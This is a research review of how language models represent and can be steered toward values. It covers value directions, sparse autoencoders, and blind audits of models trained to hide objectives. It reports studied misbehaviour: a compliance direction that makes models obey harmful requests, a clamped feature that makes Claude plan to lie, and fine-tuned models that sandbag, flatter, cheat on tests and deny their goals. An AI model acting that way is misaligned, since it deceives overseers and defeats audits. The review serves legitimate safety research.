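Stories about other people's values may not reveal what happens when a model expresses a value itself. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used models' own replies instead. They had a model answer 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, both without special instructions and when told to prioritise one of Schwartz's values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers took the difference in means for each condition.

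This gave a prompted direction and an intrinsic direction, which came from the unprompted replies. The method reflects the model's own behavior more closely than ConVA does, but it controls context less well. A reply about hiking in Peru is more likely to express a love of novelty than one about tax forms, so an intrinsic direction may partly represent the topics where a value tends to come up.

For each value, the two directions partly overlapped. To test how much the overlap mattered, Han and colleagues subtracted from each direction the part that lay along the other, the same calculation used to ablate a direction from an activation. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the original directions and with what remained of each.

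On a six-point questionnaire in five languages, the intrinsic directions raised scores for the target values by 1.74 points on average, and the prompted ones by 2.21. Removing the overlap between the two kinds of direction reduced these gains to 0.47 and 1.62. In free-form answers scored out of ten, it roughly halved both gains, from 0.98 to 0.48 and from 1.04 to 0.52. Some loss was inevitable because the subtraction also shortens a direction. Even so, most of the intrinsic directions' effect on the questionnaire seems to come from what they share with the prompted ones.

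The shared part seems to represent the meaning of the values. Han and colleagues plotted the shared directions for all ten values on a plane, and the arrangement roughly matched Schwartz's circle. The differences between intrinsic and prompted directions did not produce this pattern. Neurons that contributed to the shared part for security responded to institutional risk and safety.

With the overlap between the two sets removed, the intrinsic directions are linked to a wider range of contexts and words than the prompted ones. For example, neurons specific to intrinsic achievement responded to personal projects and overcoming setbacks, even where nobody mentioned achievement. Neurons specific to prompted security responded more to obvious words such as "warning" and "threat". In replies steered by what remained of the intrinsic directions, about 40 per cent of the two-word sequences were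 distinct, compared with 20 per cent for the prompted ones.

The most worrying difference is that prompting adds a component largely unrelated to any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value, and the ten results pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. They suspected that the common part represented compliance with instructions. To test this, they gave models harmful requests along with instructions to comply. Steering along the average difference raised the attack success rate from 13 to 97 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, and from 27 to 89 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. It also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translation.

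Strengthening a benevolence direction built from prompted replies might therefore make a model kinder in ordinary conversation but also more willing to obey someone malicious. A questionnaire about benevolence would detect only the added kindness.

Han and colleagues also tested whether steering affected actions in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark based on text adventure games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. This is better evidence than questionnaire scores because the model had to choose what a character would do. They had limited the steering strength so that the model lost less than five points on MMLU, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation for the results.

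### Following pain and pleasure into a choice

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) traced a quantity represented inside Gemma 2 9B through to a single decision. They asked the model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In some prompts, they added that choosing 3 would cause pain or that choosing 2 would give pleasure. Pain and pleasure are not values in the same sense as honesty, but the experiment shows how much harder it is to establish that a model uses a quantity than that it represents one.

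Without pain or pleasure, the model chose 3 in all 50 trials. When 3 came with pain on a numerical scale, the model chose it in none of the 498 valid trials, even though some of the pain was very mild. It chose 2 in 98 per cent of trials that gave the level of pleasure as a number, but in only one of 400 trials that described the pleasure in words such as "intense". These descriptions clearly affected the model's choices, but not in a way that suggests it consistently weighed pleasure against points.

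Bianco and Shiller's linear probes perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the first layers. This is weak evidence because they fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts. The probes may also have detected little more than the word "pain" or "pleasure". Bianco and Shiller report that a classifier using only word counts scored 0.741, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That is puzzlingly low, since either word is enough to tell the prompts apart.

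To test sufficiency, they took the difference in means between pleasure and pain prompts, scaled it to length 1 and added multiples of this direction at layer 15. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for answering 2 and 3 (the score for 2 minus the score for 3), which started at 1.25. If those are the only options, this gap means a 78 per cent chance of choosing 2. Adding 200 times the direction increased the gap by 0.94, which raised the chance to 90 per cent. Subtracting the same amount reduced the gap by 1.56, which lowered the chance to 42 per cent. Adding or subtracting small multiples had almost no effect.

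As a check, they also steered along the direction that directly favours the output "2" over "3". A push of the same size changed the gap by 50 to 59, so the pain-pleasure direction had only a small fraction of the influence possible at that point. They didn't try random directions, which might also shift the gap slightly at such extreme strengths. At layer 13, the effect reversed, and pushing towards pleasure made the model less likely to choose "2".

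The evidence of necessity was even weaker. Ablating the direction at layer 15 reduced the gap by only 0.125, and replacing the whole activation with the average for pain or pleasure prompts didn't change it at all. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model holds the information in several places, and that their averages may have been poor substitutes for a matching prompt. Steering the combined output of the attention heads at layer 14 had about twice the effect on increases, at 2.00, but no single head contributed much, since swapping individual heads changed the gap by at most 0.063. Nearly all the reported values are multiples of 0.0625 or half that, so the smallest effects may just be numerical rounding.

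They examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, and the decision may depend on later ones. They make clear that their results don't show that the model feels anything. The results show that a quantity can be easy to read, and that a strong intervention on it can shift a choice, even when there is almost no evidence that the choice normally depends on it at that point in the network.

### Holding a value and being made to express it

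*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a control handle, which successful steering identifies, from an internal variable that the model uses to compute its behaviour. To show that the handle corresponds to such a variable, researchers would also need other evidence, such as that it works on different inputs and affects only one concept. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together are a stronger test than either alone. They are, but a model could still pass both tests for a value it doesn't hold.

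Steering a model towards a value doesn't prove that the model holds it. ConVA steered Llama 2 towards all ten of Schwartz's values, including power and universalism, which conflict. It succeeded about as often when the prompt told the model to play someone who violated the value. If steerability were proof, Llama 2 would hold all ten values, whatever its instructions.

A model may hold conflicting values, as people do, and steering might strengthen one that it already holds weakly. This is especially plausible for the intrinsic directions, which come from what models do without being told. But steering doesn't measure how strongly the unsteered model holds a value. Steering towards moral foundations and steering with emotion directions have the same limitation.

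Steerability is therefore good evidence that a model can be made to express a value, but not that it holds the value. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to change the model's behaviour, provided that the steering stays on and its side effects are tolerable. Evidence that a model holds a value has to come from ablation, in situations where acting on the value puts the model at a disadvantage. The experiment on honesty heads comes closest, because masking them did more damage than masking random heads in every model. But those models were answering trivia questions, where lying brought no advantage.

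## Sparse autoencoders and the naming of features

The experiments on value heads and value directions all started with a chosen value and labelled examples of it. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), people give features names such as "fairness" or "deception" only after training. How much we can learn from such a name depends on how the SAE finds its features and how people label them.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

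An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary, and replaces any negative number with zero. Each feature also has a direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's number and adds up the results, along with a constant, to rebuild the activation.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss, a number that gets lower as the SAE improves. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the average over many activations of

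‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the activation x. Each f is the strength of one feature, measured with the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty on that strength.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and an activation contains a single concept at strength 1. Leaving the matching feature off gives a loss of 1. Setting it to 0.9 gives 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, the lowest possible loss. But if the concept's strength is only 0.1, leaving the feature off gives a loss of 0.01 and setting it to 0.1 gives 0.02, so the SAE learns to leave the feature off. The penalty keeps the list of active features short enough to read, but it also means the SAE misses faint traces of concepts.

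Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. The dictionary may have had no feature for some of the remaining variance, but the penalty also weakens features that are present, as in the example above. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

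### From top examples to a name

A person or a language model usually names a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. If a feature is active in 10,000 places and someone names it after reading the top 20, the name is based on 0.2 per cent of those places.

Templeton and colleagues tested the names they gave to four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, by having another Claude model rate how well each name fit about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The names fit the strongest activations well and weaker ones less well, and the bridge feature was slightly active for other San Francisco landmarks. They had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how well a typical name fits.

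The ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second much harder to measure. A developer who wanted to detect dishonesty would need to test both.

Naming a feature accurately can take several experiments. Templeton and colleagues concluded that one feature represented errors in code. It responded to a misspelt variable in a computer program and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English, so "typo" would have been the wrong name. When they raised the feature's activity, the model reported an error in a program that had none. Programmers mostly agree on what counts as an error, which made the name easy to check. A feature named "unfairness" would be much harder to check in the same way.

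### Deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet

The millions of features included some for deception, secrecy, power-seeking, bias and sycophantic praise. Templeton and colleagues tested several of them by clamping, or fixing a feature's activity at a chosen level while the model runs. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying was old, but with the sycophantic praise feature clamped to five times its usual maximum, it called the user an unmatched genius. With the secrecy feature also at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

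"Scaling Monosemanticity" also describes a test in which Claude was asked to forget a word. Claude can't do this, because the word is still in the text it is processing, but it normally claims to have forgotten. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply, and clamping it at twice its maximum made Claude state the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The second result is a rare case of a named honesty feature making a model more honest, but it comes from a single prompt and shows only that clamping the feature was sufficient to change the answer.

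Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from lying. When users asked Claude about itself, the active features included one for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. Claude may have used this feature to explain that it was harmless, so the activation doesn't mean that it planned to threaten anyone. Similarly, Claude may use features for emotions when it tells people that it has none.

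### Features against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAE features could detect harmful requests better than a linear probe. They expected features to do better on unfamiliar data because a probe can use any quirk that separates harmful from harmless requests in its training examples, whereas a few features for concepts like danger and violence might capture what harmful requests have in common more generally.

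The study used about 4,000 training prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested the results on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked the model only to do something like count its words. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks from the training prompts.

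The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 features worked on familiar data but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

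Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. On familiar test prompts, the difference was only 0.002. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe was combining many other concepts. The researchers couldn't tell how much each explanation contributed, but they decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

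The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two groups, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training either method, so the linear probe benefited from the correction of a flaw found with the SAE.

The result also holds for simpler concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE features with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks, such as detecting whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Some tests used few examples or wrong labels, where SAE features seemed most likely to help. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets like the one with the question marks.

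### AxBench and the cost of a bad name

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatically generated names of existing SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. Methods that need examples received 144 labelled texts per concept. In the steering test, another language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

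| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute and changes a model through a small number of added weights. It steered much better than any method in the table that adds a direction, but asking the model for the concept worked best.

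The two SAE rows differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the feature. The feature whose name matched the concept scored 0.695 on detection, while the one that best separated the labelled texts scored 0.917. A researcher who searches a dictionary for "fairness" and takes the first match may miss a much better detector.

Some of that improvement may come from how the test was built. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the texts that contained a concept, while the Gemma models wrote most of the texts that didn't. A method given labelled examples could therefore score well partly by recognising which model wrote a text, and counting words did almost as well as the best SAE feature. This difference in writers can't explain the steering results, where choosing a feature with labelled texts didn't help.

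Wu and colleagues accept that bad names partly explain the SAEs' poor performance. The automatic names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by choosing and naming features with a supervised method. SAEs then came close to LoRA on AxBench, a large improvement that suggests much of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features. If LoRA's average of 0.615 is a guide, though, SAEs would still be well behind a plain request. Supervision also requires examples of the concept, and part of the appeal of SAEs is that nobody has to provide them.

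SAEs might still be useful when examples are very scarce. In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues used the same handful of prompts both to find a feature and to compute a difference in means. The feature often steered Claude as intended when the difference in means did not. It is unclear how much this matters for values, since a language model can easily write hundreds of examples.

### Training the same SAE twice

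Training a new SAE on a network doesn't change the network, so if features were the network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

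Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

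SAEs with a fixed limit on the number of active features were less consistent than those with a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of penalty-based SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. When a feature has no match, the other SAE may still represent the same information across several features.

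Many features without a match were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. So even if a "fairness" feature is described accurately, another SAE might not find it. Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary doesn't show whether separately trained SAEs would find the same features, because they trained a single SAE to fit several models at once.

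### Splitting and combining

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes on Claude and found one San Francisco feature in the smallest, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, in which a broad feature divides into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined what a larger dictionary adds. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that improved the rebuilt activations had added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made them worse had duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no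 close counterpart in the dictionary half its size.

Other features in the larger dictionaries combined several from the smaller ones. The penalty makes such combinations more likely. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for unfairness and for pay, and a text about an underpaid worker activates both at strength 1. With a separate feature for each direction, rebuilding the activation exactly incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for unfair pay, pointing midway between the two directions, can rebuild it at strength √2 ≈ 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to include a feature for unfair pay, even if the network has no separate concept of it.

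The general unfairness feature would then stay off when the text is about unfair pay, even though the network still represents unfairness just as strongly. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case, in which a feature for words that begin with L may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. A monitor based on the general feature would miss the kinds of unfairness common enough to have their own features.

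Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions to break combined features into parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic concepts, and they suggest trying several sizes for each task.

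Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers have also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

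An untrained network is another useful control, as it was for Reblitz-Richardson's probes. Its activations already differ from word to word, so an SAE could find easily named features in it. Before concluding that a fairness feature reflects what the network learned, a researcher would need to check that the same procedure doesn't produce an equally convincing one from random weights.

### Using features to find what nobody asked about

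In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results mostly come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. Detection and steering both begin with a known concept. An SAE is at a disadvantage in detection because its reconstruction of an activation can't contain more information about the concept than the original activation. They think SAEs are much better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

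This fairly describes where SAEs have done well, and it explains why auditors and developers studying their own models still use them. But it is only a partial defence of SAEs. Finding the flaw in the harmful-request data was the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind, and Kantamneni and colleagues could make similar discoveries without an SAE. Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they point to some recent positive results.

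Discovering features could help with the identification problem even when the value is known, by revealing rival concepts that nobody thought to control for. A researcher who has collected examples of fairness could check which features best separate them from the controls. If one of these features responds to courtrooms, the examples probably contain too many trials, and the researcher can add examples set elsewhere. The dictionary may lack features for other rival concepts, but correcting for even one would make the resulting direction more accurate.

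### What "the fairness feature" refers to

A "fairness" feature is one entry in a dictionary whose contents depend on its size, the layer and the random seed. The name describes the passages where the feature is most active. Its weaker activity may have little to do with fairness, and the feature may stay off in many situations where fairness matters. The name can be misleading, as with Yu and colleagues' "fairness" feature, which responded to the quality of medical evidence.

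Suppose a larger dictionary has separate features for unfair pay, biased juries, cheating at games and the phrase "to be fair". None of them represents fairness as a whole. A developer who wanted to retarget a system at fairness would have to decide which features to combine and how much weight to give each. With equal weights, if cheating at games were the easiest to prevent, the system might do that and neglect biased juries. The SAE can't supply the right weights, because its training rewards only accurate reconstruction and low activity. The weights would have to come from people's judgements about examples, which a difference in means or a linear probe also needs.

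Unusual forms of fairness may have no feature of their own. In the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every one. A concept had a better than even chance of having its own feature only if its frequency in the training text was at least roughly one divided by the number of active features. With 12 million active features, that is about once in every 12 million words or pieces of words. Fairness between people and their digital copies probably appears less often than that. Claude might still represent it by combining other features, just as "large city" and "New York state" together could pick out New York City, but nobody would find it by searching the dictionary for its name.

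## Tests on models whose objective is known

A researcher who searches Claude's features for fairness and finds nothing can't tell whether Claude lacks the concept or the search missed it. A positive result is also hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what an ordinary model values. Researchers have therefore begun to make models with an objective or habit they chose themselves. They do this by fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it further on a small dataset. Then they ask people or other models to work out what the objective or habit is. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

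The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but they don't know how the network represents it. Most of these tests therefore score whether an investigator can name the objective, which is sometimes possible without finding anything inside the network.

### Blind audits of a hidden objective

Later tests took much of their design from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that developers use to score replies during training. A model with this objective pursues the scores themselves instead of the qualities they were meant to measure. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, then had teams look for the objective without being told what it was.

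*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams did so by inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is encouraging, since SAEs suit exploratory tasks like this one. However, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar audit with eight techniques, and the teams' success doesn't show how much the SAE added to the other methods. Four teams is also a small sample, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the objective.

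In another auditing game from 2025, some models deliberately underperformed on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that sending prompts and reading the replies was not enough to identify them.

### Fifty-six models and a tireless investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model as the investigator to make audits repeatable. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or withholding information from people who might harm animals. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown it.

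Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models to imitate replies with the confession edited out, and for others the training also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of discouraging confessions gave 56 models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues used a generous standard, counting an investigation as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

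The best tool raised the investigator's success rate to 58.0 per cent without using the model's activations. A separate language model wrote many varied text openings, with no sign that they were part of a chat, and the tool had the tested model continue them. When the investigator had to write its own openings, its success rate stayed at about 35 per cent, so the variety of the prompts mattered more than the kind of access. The tool worked best on models trained on documents, where the success rate exceeded 80 per cent. These models had learned to write documents about the assistant, so in many cases the tool may have recovered something like the training data.

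Five other tools used activations: an SAE, two kinds of steering, an activation verbalizer, and the logit lens, which shows what words a model would predict if its computation stopped at a middle layer. On average, these tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents and edited confessions. They made almost no difference for the equivalent models trained on conversations. Where training had penalised confessions, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The gain may be slightly inflated, because Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on six of the 14 models in the group that benefited.

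The SAE gave little benefit overall, but it helped with one model that opposed AI regulation. Features for AI governance and criticism of governments led the investigator to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 without the SAE. However, this model was one of the six used for development, and the investigator succeeded 14 times with the verbalizer and 15 times with each of two prompting tools.

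### When better evidence doesn't help the investigator

A tool can produce useful evidence that the investigator fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed the investigator features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and puzzles and never tested for the cheating.

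The investigator also had trouble with tools that do not involve interpretability. It misread summaries of conversations in which a model grew steadily more enthusiastic, and concluded that the model was sycophantic. In two thirds of the investigations where it could use text completion without prepared openings, it never did. A more capable investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools, though it would also be better at asking questions.

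Honesty steering failed for a different reason. Sheshadri and colleagues computed an honesty direction from pairs of honest and dishonest replies, then showed the investigator each model's answers with and without steering. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to misconduct that they had not been trained to commit, and the investigator wasted time following this up. The direction apparently made the models more willing to confess, whether or not the confession was true. Someone who tested it only on models that had been trained to misbehave could easily have concluded that it made them more honest.

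Among the 14 behaviours, concern for animals is the closest to a value, and it was one of the easiest to find. The investigator identified it in 60 of 64 investigations just by talking to the models. Interpretability would be more useful for values that rarely affect what a model says. One behaviour of this kind was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that used activations helped to find it, perhaps because the SAE, the logit lens and the verbalizer all read activations from 50 generic prompts, which were unlikely to make the model represent Anthropic's staff. The investigator found it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on two of the models with a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

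### Secrets that a model uses but won't state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether tools could reveal a fact instead of an objective. They made three families of models:

- One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it.
- One followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal what the instruction was.
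- One gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender.

A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without extra evidence.

For the encoded instruction and the user's gender, the most effective method was to write the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish. This and a similar method, in which the model wrote the user's next message, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The logit lens and SAE features also helped, but less. Lists of words helped the guesser more than written descriptions of SAE features, which were often too broad to identify a specific secret.

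Cywiński and colleagues included a control that many studies of values lack. They extracted the same kind of evidence from the original models, before fine-tuning, and gave it to the guesser. This evidence helped only with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In the other cases it didn't help, and it sometimes misled the guesser. The useful evidence must therefore have come mostly from what the models learned about their secrets during fine-tuning.

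Almost nothing worked when the guesser had to find the secret word from the model's replies to direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse to answer without first recalling its secret, so the secret may not be in its activations while it refuses. Similarly, a model that refuses every question about a fraud may never have to weigh honesty against anything, and its activations during the refusal would then reveal little about how much honesty matters to it.

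### Moving the cheese

These audits tested whether investigators could discover an objective, but none tested whether they could replace one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to testing retargeting. One of them, Alex Turner, had argued that the genome can't point to learned concepts. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained by reward to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right.

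When the cheese was outside the top right of the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. Mini and colleagues predicted which it would do with 82.4 per cent accuracy using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Training to find cheese had therefore produced at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one the network pursued.

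About halfway through the network, its activation consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels for different mazes and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also affect the network's choices in other ways.

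Next, the team changed one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5. The network often went towards the place that matched the edited number instead of the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across the maze, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to a target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

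These scores give the network little chance of completing a long route without a wrong turn. If each move has a 0.647 probability of being correct, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3 per cent. At 0.695, it is about 2.6 per cent. The network can recover from a wrong turn, so it will reach the target more often than this, but the edit gives only partial control. The network was hardest to redirect to places far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team didn't find.

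Mini and colleagues steered the network with a direction calculated as the difference between its activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this direction made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar direction that represented the top-right corner attracted the network to that corner, while subtracting it did nothing. A researcher who had tried only adding or only subtracting could have reached the wrong conclusion about either direction.

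The experiment impressively demonstrates control over the network, but it tests only part of Wentworth's proposal. Editing the channel made the network act as though the cheese were somewhere else, but didn't make it head for something other than cheese, such as the nearest dead end. A similar edit for honesty would change which statements a model treats as honest, without changing how strongly it favors honesty. The network's representation of cheese is also unusually easy to look for, because a researcher can move the cheese around the maze and watch which activations change.

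### Goals and plans in later agents

More recent studies have looked at how trained agents represent plans as well as goals. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained by reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. Some of the network's channels store future moves. A high number at one position in these channels means that the agent will later push a box from that position in a particular direction.

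The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another plan can replace it. This is evidence for Wentworth's view that training can produce something like a search process without anyone programming the network to plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues have worked out only part of the network, and the rest may contain the goal-specific shortcuts that Shah expected.

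*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested the effect of changing how an agent represents its surroundings. The agent heads for places whose internal representations resemble that of its goal. When the researchers fixed the representation of a patch in one room, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on journeys that ended at the real goal. As with the maze network, changing which places the agent represented as similar to its goal changed its route.

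*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a language model agent that moved around a grid. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The model encoded the map nonlinearly, so linear methods might miss some of it. As the model reasoned before moving, its activations represented the map less and the next action more. A researcher looking for a goal could therefore get different results depending on when they read the activations.

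### Why planted objectives may be easier to find

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave a trace that has little to do with how a model normally represents its goals. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took 33 fine-tuned models and subtracted each original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned version, using the first five tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The average difference still revealed the topic. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, for example, it pointed to words such as "culinary".

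An investigator with this evidence identified the broad objective of 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for the best investigator that could only talk to them. It gave a fairly detailed and accurate description in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the trace appears because, when every training example is about baking, a network can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's value. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace were a form of overfitting. The researchers found little or no trace after the broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant.

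In an earlier draft of the paper by Cywiński and colleagues, tools that read activations were unrealistically successful at finding the secret word. The team retrained the word and gender models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related data, and the tools' advantage shrank.

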